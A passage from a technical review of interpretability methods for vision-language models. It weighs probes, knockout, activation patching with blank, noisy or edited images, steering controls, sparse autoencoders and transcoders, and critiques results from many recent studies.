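The model used almost only the image tokens when it recognised objects. But when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to those tokens, accuracy did not fall, because the question's tokens also carried the object's identity and the model could use them instead. Blocking attention in this way (knockout) showed what the model could do without a connection, while patching came closer to showing what it normally used.

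This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little information flowing directly from the image to the last position. The prompt could matter too. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, recognition relied more on the question's tokens. Three of the six question types in the LLaVA study also listed possible answers. Direct flow was visible for only one type, an open question about an object.

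The direct route also limits the claim that image information arrives too late. If the last position can read an object's identity from the image tokens in late layers, the information arrives early enough to name the object, though it may still arrive too late for early MLPs to retrieve facts about it.

In video, the route visual information takes through the model depends on where the prompt describes what the model has to check. Testa, Wong and colleagues (*From Vision to Language*, 2026) gave two seven-billion-parameter models short videos and two Italian descriptions, one of them subtly wrong. For questions about space and causes, blocking attention from one description to the video lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 8.8 points, while blocking attention from the instruction to the video changed accuracy by less than one point. This makes sense, because the instruction only told the model to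 choose the correct description.

The results were different for descriptions of the order of events. Even with the full video, the models preferred the right description only 43–44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of this was due to wording. When the right description contained a word for "while", the models chose it only 13% and 17% of the time, and their scores barely changed without the video. The internal results for these questions may therefore reflect the models' preferences for certain words as much as how they follow events in a video.

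### What training on images does to text

Training on images can also change how a model handles text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs in the Qwen family could beat the language models they were built on at finding information in long texts. In the harder of two tasks, the text lists who lives in which city and who likes which food, and the model must answer a question such as where the person who likes oranges lives. Average accuracy on this task was 48.2% for Qwen3 and 63.5% for Qwen3-VL. The VLM's advantage was 5.4 points in the previous generation and 0.2 in the one before that.

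To study the cause, they trained a small 12-layer model on a similar puzzle. The text might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. The model should answer "item A" when asked about "red". It learned to do this perfectly with up to eight objects, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

The researchers then replaced the descriptions with images of the shapes and continued training. Finally, they trained on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images, still with no more than eight objects. Accuracy on the longer text-only lists rose to 69.5%.

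They attribute the improvement to a change in binding, which is how the model links the colour to the shape and the shape to the item. With positional binding, the model stores the red object's position as first and retrieves the item that belongs to the first object. This can fail when the list is longer than any in training. With symbolic binding, the model follows the content from "red" to "circle" to "item A", which works wherever the objects appear.

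Activation patching can test whether a model identifies an object by its position or by its content. In a simplified example, the original text lists the red circle first and the green triangle second, and a second text reverses them. Both prompts ask about "red". The researcher saves a hidden state from the reversed run and inserts it into the original run. The model should then give the triangle's item if the state encodes "the second object", or the circle's item if it encodes "the red object". In tests of this kind, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, while the image-trained model relied mainly on content.

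Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage positional binding because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. But an image also uses many more tokens than a short description, so the image-trained model may have benefited just from seeing longer inputs. To test this, they inserted meaningless tokens into the text during further training. This raised accuracy on long lists to 57.5% for the text-only model and 83.6% for the image-trained model.

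The comparison between image training alone and meaningless tokens alone is inconclusive. Buzeta and colleagues give standard errors of 3.3 points for the 69.5% and 6.8 points for the 57.5%, so the 12-point difference could be due to chance. The 26-point difference between the two models trained with meaningless tokens is much harder to attribute to chance and suggests that images add something beyond length.

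In all three generations of the full-sized Qwen models, the VLM had a higher ratio of symbolic to positional binding than its language model. The ratio rose most in Qwen3, from 1.82 to 2.46, and Qwen3-VL also had the largest accuracy advantage. The other two generations don't fit this pattern, because the ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5 but accuracy hardly changed in Qwen2. The released VLMs may also differ from their language models in more than their exposure to images, so the small model is better evidence that image training caused the change.

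## Does information found inside a model show that the model uses it?

Finding information in a model's hidden states with a probe does not by itself show that the model uses it. The information may not even have come from the picture. Both problems affect much of the evidence on whether models fail to see or fail to use what they see, because claims that a model has seen something usually rest on a probe.

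### What a probe can get right for the wrong reasons

A probe for the colour of a banana may instead detect something correlated with colour, such as leaves. Text can also contain such correlates. *CARD* (2026) probes VLMs for beliefs, but some of its false-belief captions contain an added clause about ignorance, which a probe could detect instead of the belief. One of its controls therefore uses the original caption and the same kind of view in both conditions.

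The probe may also work out the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model of the time. For a control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "banana" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

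$$\text{selectivity} = a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

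*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.5% on them, although another test in the paper indicated that this probe learned less by itself than the other probes did. If the hidden states identify each word clearly, that also makes random labels easy to learn.

Researchers who study VLMs often shuffle the labels example by example instead. Each training picture then has its own random label, so there is no rule to learn, and even a very large probe can only guess on new pictures. This control measures the accuracy of guessing. It does not show how much of the real task the probe could have learned by itself, and it does not rule out correlated features, because shuffling breaks their link to the labels too.

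A researcher can rule out a particular correlate by designing a control that preserves it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text-only models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe might detect only a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the relationship between position and helpfulness. The real probes still outperformed these controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

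### The VLM-Lens experiments

Sheta and colleagues used shuffled labels when they demonstrated their toolkit, VLM-Lens, in October 2025. They gave eight VLMs computer-generated pictures of simple shapes from the CLEVR dataset, with questions about colour, material, number, shape and size, and a sixth set of yes/no questions. For each picture and question, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens, once at the middle layer and once at the last. They then trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units to predict the answer from these averages, using 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. For comparison, they trained a second network on shuffled labels.

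The probes for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many of the question sets. Those for LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the control, though the difference was usually statistically significant. Colour was the easiest property to read across models. The researchers interpret LLaVA's small margin over the control as a sign of weaker competence.

These results show that the hidden states predict the answers better than chance, but not that the prediction depends on the picture, because the average also included the question's tokens. If the wording of CLEVR's questions favours certain answers, the main probe can use that pattern to outperform the shuffled control. Running the same probe with blank pictures would have tested whether the picture mattered.

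The experiment also doesn't show whether the VLM or the probe did the reasoning. Answering one question requires finding the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object. A probe with 512 hidden units might find the answer by combining separate pieces of information about the scene and the question, even if the VLM never combined them. Hewitt and Liang considered probes with hundreds of hidden units larger than necessary. LLaVA's low scores are ambiguous too, because averaging over hundreds of image tokens may obscure the details of a single object. Sheta and colleagues did not change any hidden states, so the experiment provides no evidence about which information the models used.

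A second experiment showed LLaVA-1.5-7B pictures of colour words in mismatched colours, such as "white" in yellow letters on a blue background, and asked it to describe the colour in one word. The model's hidden states were then compared with those for reference pictures of each colour. The colour named by the word, the colour of the letters and the colour of the background all left a detectable trace. The background's trace was strongest and the letters' weakest, which may reflect how much of the picture each covers. The comparison doesn't show which colour determined the model's answer.

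### A gain that did not need the picture

Intervening on a signal inside a model can give misleading evidence about whether the model is able to use it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, reasoned that if strengthening a signal improves a model's answers, the model must be able to use that signal. This reasoning led to a result that looked convincing, but they then showed that it was wrong.

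They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, with two options per question. They also trained linear probes to predict the right answer from the hidden state at the position where the model answers. Finally, they repeated the questions with a plain grey image in place of the picture.

| Direction | Questions | Best probe accuracy | Model's accuracy with the picture | Model's accuracy with a grey image |
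|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 153 | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

Without the grey-image column, the vertical questions look like a clear case of unused knowledge. The probe is right 94% of the time, while the model does little better than the 50% expected from guessing. To release the knowledge, the researchers chose the 64 neurons whose activity best separated "above" from "below" in a band of later layers. They then added the neurons' combined signal back into the model:

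$$\gamma\left(\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(d'_i)\,a_i\right)\hat{d}_\ell$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $d'_i$ measures how well that neuron separates the two answers, $\hat{d}_\ell$ is the direction that separates the answers at layer $\ell$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. With $\gamma$ at 2, accuracy on vertical questions rose from 58.5% to 79.0%, while accuracy on horizontal questions hardly changed. The same change in early layers had no effect.

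The researchers then repeated the intervention with the grey image. Accuracy rose by 19.1 points, from 59.6% to 78.7%. The part of the gain that depended on the picture is therefore

$$(79.0 - 58.5) - (78.7 - 59.6) = 20.5 - 19.1 = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

or about five questions out of 376, which could easily be chance. After the intervention, the model did only 0.3 points better with the picture than without it. The general rule is to repeat any such intervention without the visual evidence and credit to the picture only the part of the gain that disappears. Equal gains could in principle come from different questions, so a comparison question by question would be stricter still.

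Liao and colleagues' figures suggest that the intervention weakened the model's default towards "above", although they conclude that it amplified this default. Before the intervention, the model with the picture was right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "above" and 40% of those whose answer was "below". The intervention raised the average of these two rates by 14 points and overall accuracy by 20.5. Since 31% of the answers were "above", the rates afterwards must have been about 96% and 71%. The intervention probably amplified knowledge associated with the objects' names, such as that lamps usually hang above tables.

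The researchers applied the grey-image test to the model's answers and to the intervention, but not to the probe, so the probe's 94% could still include visual information that the model doesn't use. This is less likely given that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 94.6% on the vertical questions, and the researchers report that such scores hardly depended on the picture. If so, nearly all the answers can be predicted from the wording, and a probe could reach 94% from the text alone.

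Because a grey image is an unusual input, the paper also tests black images, noise, scrambled pictures and real pictures from other questions. The real but mismatched pictures are the most informative. They reduced horizontal accuracy (averaged over the two answers) from 82.6% to 50.7%, but vertical accuracy only from 69.8% to 68.6%. Scrambled pictures reduced vertical accuracy more, to 60.5%, so the controls agree less than the paper suggests.

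### Worse than guessing on depth

On questions about depth, the model scored below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so its use of the picture caused the errors. Liao and colleagues infer that the model perceives depth but reports it the wrong way round. The model and the benchmark may instead differ in what "in front" means. The same model scored 99.5% on a front/behind test with objects close together and 72.8% on another benchmark's questions about which object was closer to the camera. Within one model family, accuracy on the original questions fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as model size increased. Reversed labels would produce this pattern too, because a model that judged depth more accurately would match them less often.

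Rewording the options as "closer" and "farther" left accuracy at 32.7%, but rewording cannot correct a reversed label. The researchers do suggest a conflict of conventions, but they attribute it to what the models learned. They also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on depth from 21.4% to 77.1% by rotating its hidden states by about 180 degrees, but reversing all of its answers would have given 78.6%.

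The study's abstract describes horizontal position as grounded in fourteen models, but three of them scored between 47% and 50% on it. The method section states that the researchers chose settings such as $\gamma$ on separate validation data, but the appendix reports that they tried values of $\gamma$ on the evaluation questions. This probably inflates the 20.5-point gain, but it matters less for the comparison with the grey image, which used the same setting.

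They also discarded one of their own experiments, in which fine-tuning a chosen set of neurons had improved vertical accuracy. Fine-tuning random neurons in the same layers worked almost as well, because 300 training steps were enough to teach the model the task. Such learning may also explain the results of their trained repairs for depth.

### When the effect does need the picture

The blank-image test can also serve as a control for an intervention. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked ten VLMs which quarter of a picture an object was in. They shifted the hidden state at the word for the object from the average for one quarter towards the average for another. They measured the effect as how many more answers moved to the new quarter than after a random shift of the same size. Effects of 15.6 and 16.8 percentage points shrank to within about 4 points of zero on a blank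 canvas.

*LIFE-VLR* (2026) steered a model with information from the right image and, for comparison, with information from the wrong image at the same strength. Accuracy was higher with the right image than with the wrong image or a random direction at every strength tested.

Wang and Xu also found that shifting the model's first answer token may not change its full answer. In Janus-Pro-7B, one intervention moved the first token to the new quarter 40 points more often than a random shift did, but steering did not change the accuracy of the written answers.

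### Readable everywhere, effective in a few layers

Ablation can also target a single direction in the hidden states. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with an early version, in which they removed the direction a probe had found and measured the change in performance. Liao and colleagues tried this on the vertical questions. Removing the probe's direction, which was the best one for reading the answer, left accuracy at 57.7%, about the same as removing a random direction. Removing the difference between the average hidden states for "above" and "below" lowered accuracy to 50.0%.

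Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found larger mismatches in models that had trained on images but were solving problems in text. They computed a direction $v$ from the difference between the average representations of text and images, then removed it from the hidden states:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha (h^\top v)\,v$$

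With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the hidden state's entire component along $v$. They compared a navigation task, in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with a task on Boolean expressions such as "not True or False".

A probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but removing $v$ affected task accuracy at only some of them. At layer 5, removal lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. At layers 6 and 7, navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points, and at layer 20 removal had no detectable effect. The probe's accuracy did not reflect these differences because the tasks use different words. The probe could separate them at any layer by detecting words such as "left" and "forward", without detecting anything spatial.

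The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The navigation questions have yes/no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Chameleon fell from 42% to about 14%, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. The researchers argue that this was not a general formatting problem because the model could still do other tasks, but removing $v$ may have disrupted how it answers this particular task. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the direction acts in early layers than that it carries spatial reasoning.

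In BAGEL, a probe found information in one direction, but removing that direction gave no evidence that spatial tasks especially depend on it. The model has one path for understanding images and another for generating them. A probe restricted to the understanding path's direction could tell the two tasks apart with 73% accuracy at layer 27, well above the average for random directions. But removing this direction in the last layers did not harm spatial tasks more than control tasks. It harmed control tasks by 7.3 points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

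The null result covers only one direction and the tasks in that comparison, so it does not show that the understanding path is irrelevant. Removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on controls. Removing the single direction more strongly also lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on spatial puzzles with five steps.

Removing Qwen3-VL-8B's direction in the early layers lowered accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 28.7 points and left the control task almost unchanged. But at layer 8, where the direction had its strongest effect, a probe restricted to it distinguished navigation from Boolean prompts only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. A researcher who searched for important directions by probing for the task would have missed this one.

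Zhang and colleagues also probed within the navigation task to avoid differences in vocabulary. They calculated where each series of steps ended and trained probes to predict whether that point was ahead of the start or behind it. Accuracy was 83–90% across ten models, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. But in most of the models, the probes were most accurate at the first layer, before the model could have followed the steps one by one. The probes may have predicted the direction from the words in the instructions.

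### Information that seems to disappear

A failed probe can also mislead. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (September 2026) tested whether vision encoders carry an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, when the picture is in greyscale. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with one of ten colours. Their linear probes received an average over all image patches. The colour probe had to predict colours for kinds of object not in its training data, so it could not just memorise that bananas are yellow.

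In five encoders, the probes' best accuracy was 40–44%, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. Chen and colleagues also converted recoloured pictures to greyscale. The probes could no longer recover the false colour but still recovered the usual one, so the signal did not come from leftover traces of the colour in the picture.

Next, they compared encoders before and after training as part of a VLM, and probed the image tokens in the decoder. The table gives the best accuracy for recognising the object.

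| VLM | Original encoder | Encoder after VLM training | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

Information about objects must still have been present in mPLUG-Owl's encoder after training, because a probe on the decoder did well. Probing the encoder alone would suggest that training had nearly destroyed its ability to recognise objects. With blank images, accuracy in the decoder stayed near the level of always choosing the most common answer, so the probe was relying on the images. Colour showed a milder version of the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 43.0% to 30.8% in the encoder and returning to 40.6% in the decoder.

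Most of the recovery in mPLUG-Owl occurred in the module between the encoder and the decoder. That module can select and combine patches, but the probe on the encoder received only their average. Chen and colleagues conclude that training rearranged the information, though they note that a non-linear probe might have found more of it in the encoder.

The probe on PaliGemma's decoder predicted an object's usual colour correctly 43.2% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 4.1% of the time when it was asked directly. Guessing among ten colours would be right 10% of the time, so the gap probably reflects how PaliGemma responds to such prompts as much as what information it contains.

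### Checking a claim that a model knows something but does not use it

Such a claim needs evidence about the model's answers, its hidden states and the link between them. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, makes a claim of this kind about safety on building sites. Zhou edited photographs to create 355 pairs, each showing the same worker near an excavator in one picture and far from it in the other. When asked whether the worker was in danger, Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised a false alarm for 74% of the far pictures and InternVL3.5-8B for all of them. The following checks, in this order, help establish what such a result means.

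1. Make sure that the model can answer in the required form, and compare its accuracy with guessing. InternVL3.5 answered "hazard" to every picture, so Zhou also compared the scores it gave to the two possible answers.
2. Test the probe on new scenes, and rule out the text as a source. Zhou kept both pictures of a pair out of the probe's training data when testing on either one, and used the same prompt throughout. Neither a familiar scene nor the wording could give the answer away. The probes still told near from far, with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL.
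3. Measure the probe separately on the model's errors and its successes, as in the blue-banana study.
4. Change the property in the picture and see whether the model's scores move. Qwen gave the near picture a higher danger score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. Both models therefore used distance to some extent. The presence of a worker had 2.4 and 3.2 times as much influence, so it is more accurate to conclude that they gave distance too little weight.
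5. Change the information inside the model, compare the effect with that of a random change of the same strength, and check the full written answers.
6. Repeat any successful intervention with a blank picture and a mismatched one, and credit to the right picture only the part of the effect that disappears.
7. Limit a negative result to what the experiment tested. If a probe fails, try other readouts and later stages. If removing one direction has no effect, try others. Zhou's changes to attention heads, neurons and directions failed to remove the bias, but feeding the probe's reading into Qwen's decision raised the share of far pictures it judged safe from 36% to 58%, while it still caught as many real hazards. The information was good enough to improve the decision, although a probe trained on labelled pairs had to extract it.

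## How must interpretability tools built for text models change for images?

Researchers developed patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders mainly on text models, where they can change one word and leave the rest of the input alone. A picture has no equivalent unit to swap, and its tokens don't correspond to entries in a vocabulary. Researchers studying images must therefore design the contrast between two runs more carefully and find other ways to identify what an internal feature represents.

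### From one word to many patches

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built a set of paired inputs that show the difference between text and images. In one text pair, a picture of a railing at a cliff edge comes with the question "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" The right answer changes, but the inputs have the same length and differ at only one position, so a researcher can compare the two runs token by token. Comparing text is harder when a model splits a word into pieces. LLaVA splits "frog" into "f" and "rog", and *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the last piece to represent the object.

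One image pair comes with the question "Can I cross now?" and shows a traffic light that is green in one picture and red in the other. The light can be anywhere and cover any number of patches, and the encoder spreads information about it to other patches. The researchers copied image tokens from the safe picture's run into the unsafe picture's run and measured how much of the "safe" verdict returned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives averages over the layers where the image tokens still mattered.

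| Image tokens copied | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Those in the edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Those outside it | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| A random set outside it, as large as the region | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The edited region typically covered less than 3% of the picture, so each token inside it had a far larger effect than most tokens outside it. But in InternVL3, the tokens outside had a larger combined effect. A researcher who patched only the tokens over the traffic light would miss much of the information about it.

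Models also differ in how they process images. Gemma 3 pools 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens and lets these tokens attend to one another in both directions, so a change in the bottom corner of an image can alter the first image token. In some models, two images of different sizes produce different numbers of tokens, so only the text after the images can be matched between the two inputs.

### Noise as the contrast

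Activation patching needs a second run in which the answer is different. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) produced one with random noise in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, following earlier work on text. They asked BLIP about the colours of things in photographs and multiplied the vectors for all 577 image patches by noise. They then restored one hidden state at a time from the clean run and calculated what share of the right answer's probability returned.

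When Palit and colleagues gave BLIP a noisy image and restored its internal states, only the last of 12 layers had much effect in the part that processes the question, and only the last three in the part that generates the answer. They suggested that either BLIP doesn't combine the picture with the text until the end, or the last layers override what earlier ones contribute. The second explanation is plausible because BLIP's layers repeatedly draw on the image through cross-attention, so after a researcher restores a state at layer 4, later layers still take in the noisy image.

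The noise was also extreme. The multipliers had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so a typical multiplier was about five times the normal size, and 42% were negative. The researchers chose this level because weaker noise made restoration trivial and stronger noise made it impossible. With noise this strong, BLIP processes vectors unlike those that real pictures produce, and its layers may respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

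In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one respect. Their method, NOTICE, might pair a picture of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". Patching BLIP's MLPs with such pairs had large effects in the middle layers, but when noise was used on the same task, only the last layer stood out. A researcher would therefore reach different conclusions about where BLIP processes the animal, depending on whether they used noise or paired photographs.

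The researchers prefer the image pairs partly because the results resemble those from swapping words and agree with earlier studies that found middle layers important. That is a reasonable basis for preferring them, but it doesn't prove that the results are right. The image pairs are also less controlled than a one-word change, because the goat may be on a different lawn in different light.

They also used the pairs to look for important attention heads. In BLIP, one head attended to the object named in the text and another attended away from it. The important heads in LLaVA did neither, and the researchers concluded that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't link words to the picture. But they had selected those heads by patching near the end of the prompt. Image information can reach the answer through the question's tokens, so heads at those earlier positions might link words to the picture.

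### One question, two conclusions

Suppose a VLM receives a picture of a puppy and the question "What animal is this?" To test whether the question's tokens carry the answer, a researcher can insert those tokens' hidden states from this run into a run with a blank image. If the model still answers "puppy", the tokens seem to carry the answer.

Salazar and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-VL-4B with random noise, a black image and a white image. The table gives the share of right answers for natural images.

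| Task | Noise | Black image | White image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

Using noise instead of a blank image hardly changes the results for the two spatial tasks, but it lowers the recognition figure by about 10 points. For recognition, all three contrasts still suggest that the question's tokens carry the object's identity, but they show only that these tokens contain enough information to name the object when the image tokens don't indicate a different one. To find out which source the model relies on, a researcher has to put conflicting information in the two, for example by inserting the puppy run's states into a run with a picture of a goat. In the earlier experiment with two real pictures, this model recognised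 objects almost entirely from the image tokens, whereas a researcher who used only blank images could easily conclude that it relied on the question's tokens.

Models also rarely encounter blank images in training, and they often respond to a missing picture by describing one that isn't there. A blank image also removes everything at once. If the contrast for "Can I cross now?" is a grey rectangle, patching will find states that carry the presence of a street, a crossing and a traffic light as well as the light's colour. Using the same street with a red light as the contrast will mostly find states that carry the colour.

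*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the picture the same and changes only the prompt, which directs the model either to the picture or to its prior knowledge. Patching between these runs finds components that help select the source of the answer, not ones that carry the colour itself.

The direction of patching also needs care. For example, replacing all the image tokens in the clean run with spoiled ones at layer 10 leaves that layer with spoiled image states and clean text states. Restoring all the text tokens in the spoiled run at the same layer produces exactly the same mixture. Testing whether the image states are necessary is therefore the same as testing whether the text states are sufficient. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes this equivalence. It compares the result of this test with that of restoring the image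 tokens, and interprets the gap as a band of layers where image and text hold the same information.

### Edited pictures

An edited picture can match a one-word change in text more closely than a second photograph does. Golovanevsky and colleagues edited pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and got results similar to those from real image pairs. But generators sometimes add faults, such as extra fingers, and can change parts of the picture that should stay the same.

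Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues removed the second problem by pasting only the edited region back into the original picture. They compared these local edits with the generator's full output and with noise. For each contrast, they identified the first layer at which copying the last token's hidden state alone restored more than half of the other verdict on average. For both the local edits and the full output, this was layer 44 in Qwen, 18 in InternVL3 and 26 in Gemma. For noise, it was layer 45, 19 and 24, respectively.

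Noise therefore led to nearly the same conclusion when it changed the model's verdict, but it did that in only 62 of 198 runs. The researchers had selected the edited pairs so that the verdict did change. The agreement also concerns the last token in decoder models, so it doesn't settle which result for BLIP is right. S and colleagues likewise found that their main result, a weak link between an image token's location and its effect on the answer, held when they replaced blur with corruption by a diffusion model. The size of the link varied, and its sign changed in LLaVA-NeXT.

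Using closely matched pairs can also leave little data, because the analysis covers only pairs that the model judged correctly. For the three models, these were 28, 15 and 23 of the 60 image pairs. Close matching also doesn't guarantee that a correct judgement depends on the image. Without any image, the models still judged 23, 16 and 10 of the 57 text pairs correctly, compared with 43, 39 and 28 with it. Repeating the analysis on pairs that the models got wrong both without an image and with a grey one identified the same layers.

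The pairs also helped locate failures. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture safe, it correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. In these cases, the hidden states over the edited region differed between the safe and unsafe pictures about as much as when the model judged correctly. The difference was much smaller in the text after the image. On a scale where the average correct case is about 0.9, the missed hazards scored 0.09 in Qwen, 0.20 in InternVL3 and 0.16 in Gemma.

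When the prompt asked about the hazard directly, these scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. The route from image to text therefore worked, but the models used it less when judging safety. Strengthening the text's attention to selected image tokens corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards.

### Describing a state or approximating a computation

Patching shows which hidden states matter but not what they contain. A single entry in a hidden state usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers try to rewrite the state in more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in three steps:

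1. It multiplies a vector $x$ by a large matrix to calculate the activity of thousands of candidate features.
2. It keeps only the strongest, such as the top 64, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It adds up one direction for each remaining feature, scaled by its activity, to rebuild the original vector.

In symbols,

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

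where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $f$ holds the feature activities and each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to bring $\hat{y}$ as close as possible to a target $y$. For an SAE, the target is the input itself, $y = x$.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of one of the model's MLPs, $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, from the input $x$. It therefore approximates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. For a picture of a green banana, an SAE might show that a "yellow" feature is active after layer 15. A transcoder might show that a "banana" feature in the input to that layer's MLP caused the MLP to add "yellow" to its output, which would be evidence of a language prior.

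Transcoders also make it possible to trace pathways. If a researcher fixes the attention weights and a few other quantities at their values in one run, the effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Together, these contributions form a graph from the image tokens and words to the answer. The part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict is an error node in the graph.

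Images complicate this method in two ways. Researchers interpret a feature in a text model by looking at the words that activate it most, but an image token has no name and may contain information from the whole picture, so they have to work out what it represents. The method also holds attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular part of the picture. This matters more in a VLM than in a text model, since a decoder like LLaVA's uses attention to move visual information into the text.

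### Tracing pathways in Gemma 3

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained transcoders for all 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. To interpret features on image tokens, they mapped where the encoder had attended, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. They then grouped features into circuits by hand. In one experiment, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, the output changed to Earth.

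The researchers ran this experiment on a copy of the model in which transcoders had replaced the MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection. The experiment shows that the features control the copy in the chosen example, but it doesn't measure how well the circuits explain Gemma itself. The work also takes a lot of compute. Interpreting the features in a single graph took about 20 hours on an H100, a GPU designed for AI.

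The software needed changes too. Yang and colleagues had to extend two libraries written for text models. Toolkits now exist for other kinds of model. For example, VLM-Lens extracts VLMs' hidden states, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) lists Prisma, by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, as an open-source toolkit for vision and video.

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in the same version of Gemma. Both had 40,960 features per layer, with at most 64 active at a time. When the model wrote captions, the pathways to nouns and adjectives led back to a few parts of the picture, usually ones that showed the thing described.

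To test this, the researchers scored each image patch by its estimated contribution to a word, removed the ten highest-scoring patches and recorded the change in the word's probability. In the examples they present, removing the patches chosen with transcoders changed the probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs. They report no average over many pictures and no comparison with removing random patches.

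There is also a mathematical reason to expect little difference. The score for a patch combines the contributions of all its features, and the features together rebuild the MLP's output:

$$\sum_i f_i d_i = \hat{y} - b_d$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. In this study, the SAEs and the transcoders both rebuilt the same MLP outputs and did so almost equally well. If the researchers simply added the contributions, the two methods should rank patches in nearly the same way. Any difference would come from the offset $b_d$ or from reconstruction errors, and so would say little about the advantage of modelling a computation.

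A second test paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. Removing the patches that the transcoders ranked highest had almost no effect, and few pathways led from the picture to the answer. The small number of pathways is useful evidence that the method doesn't show visual influence where there is none. The removal test is less informative, because removing any patches should have little effect when the picture is irrelevant.

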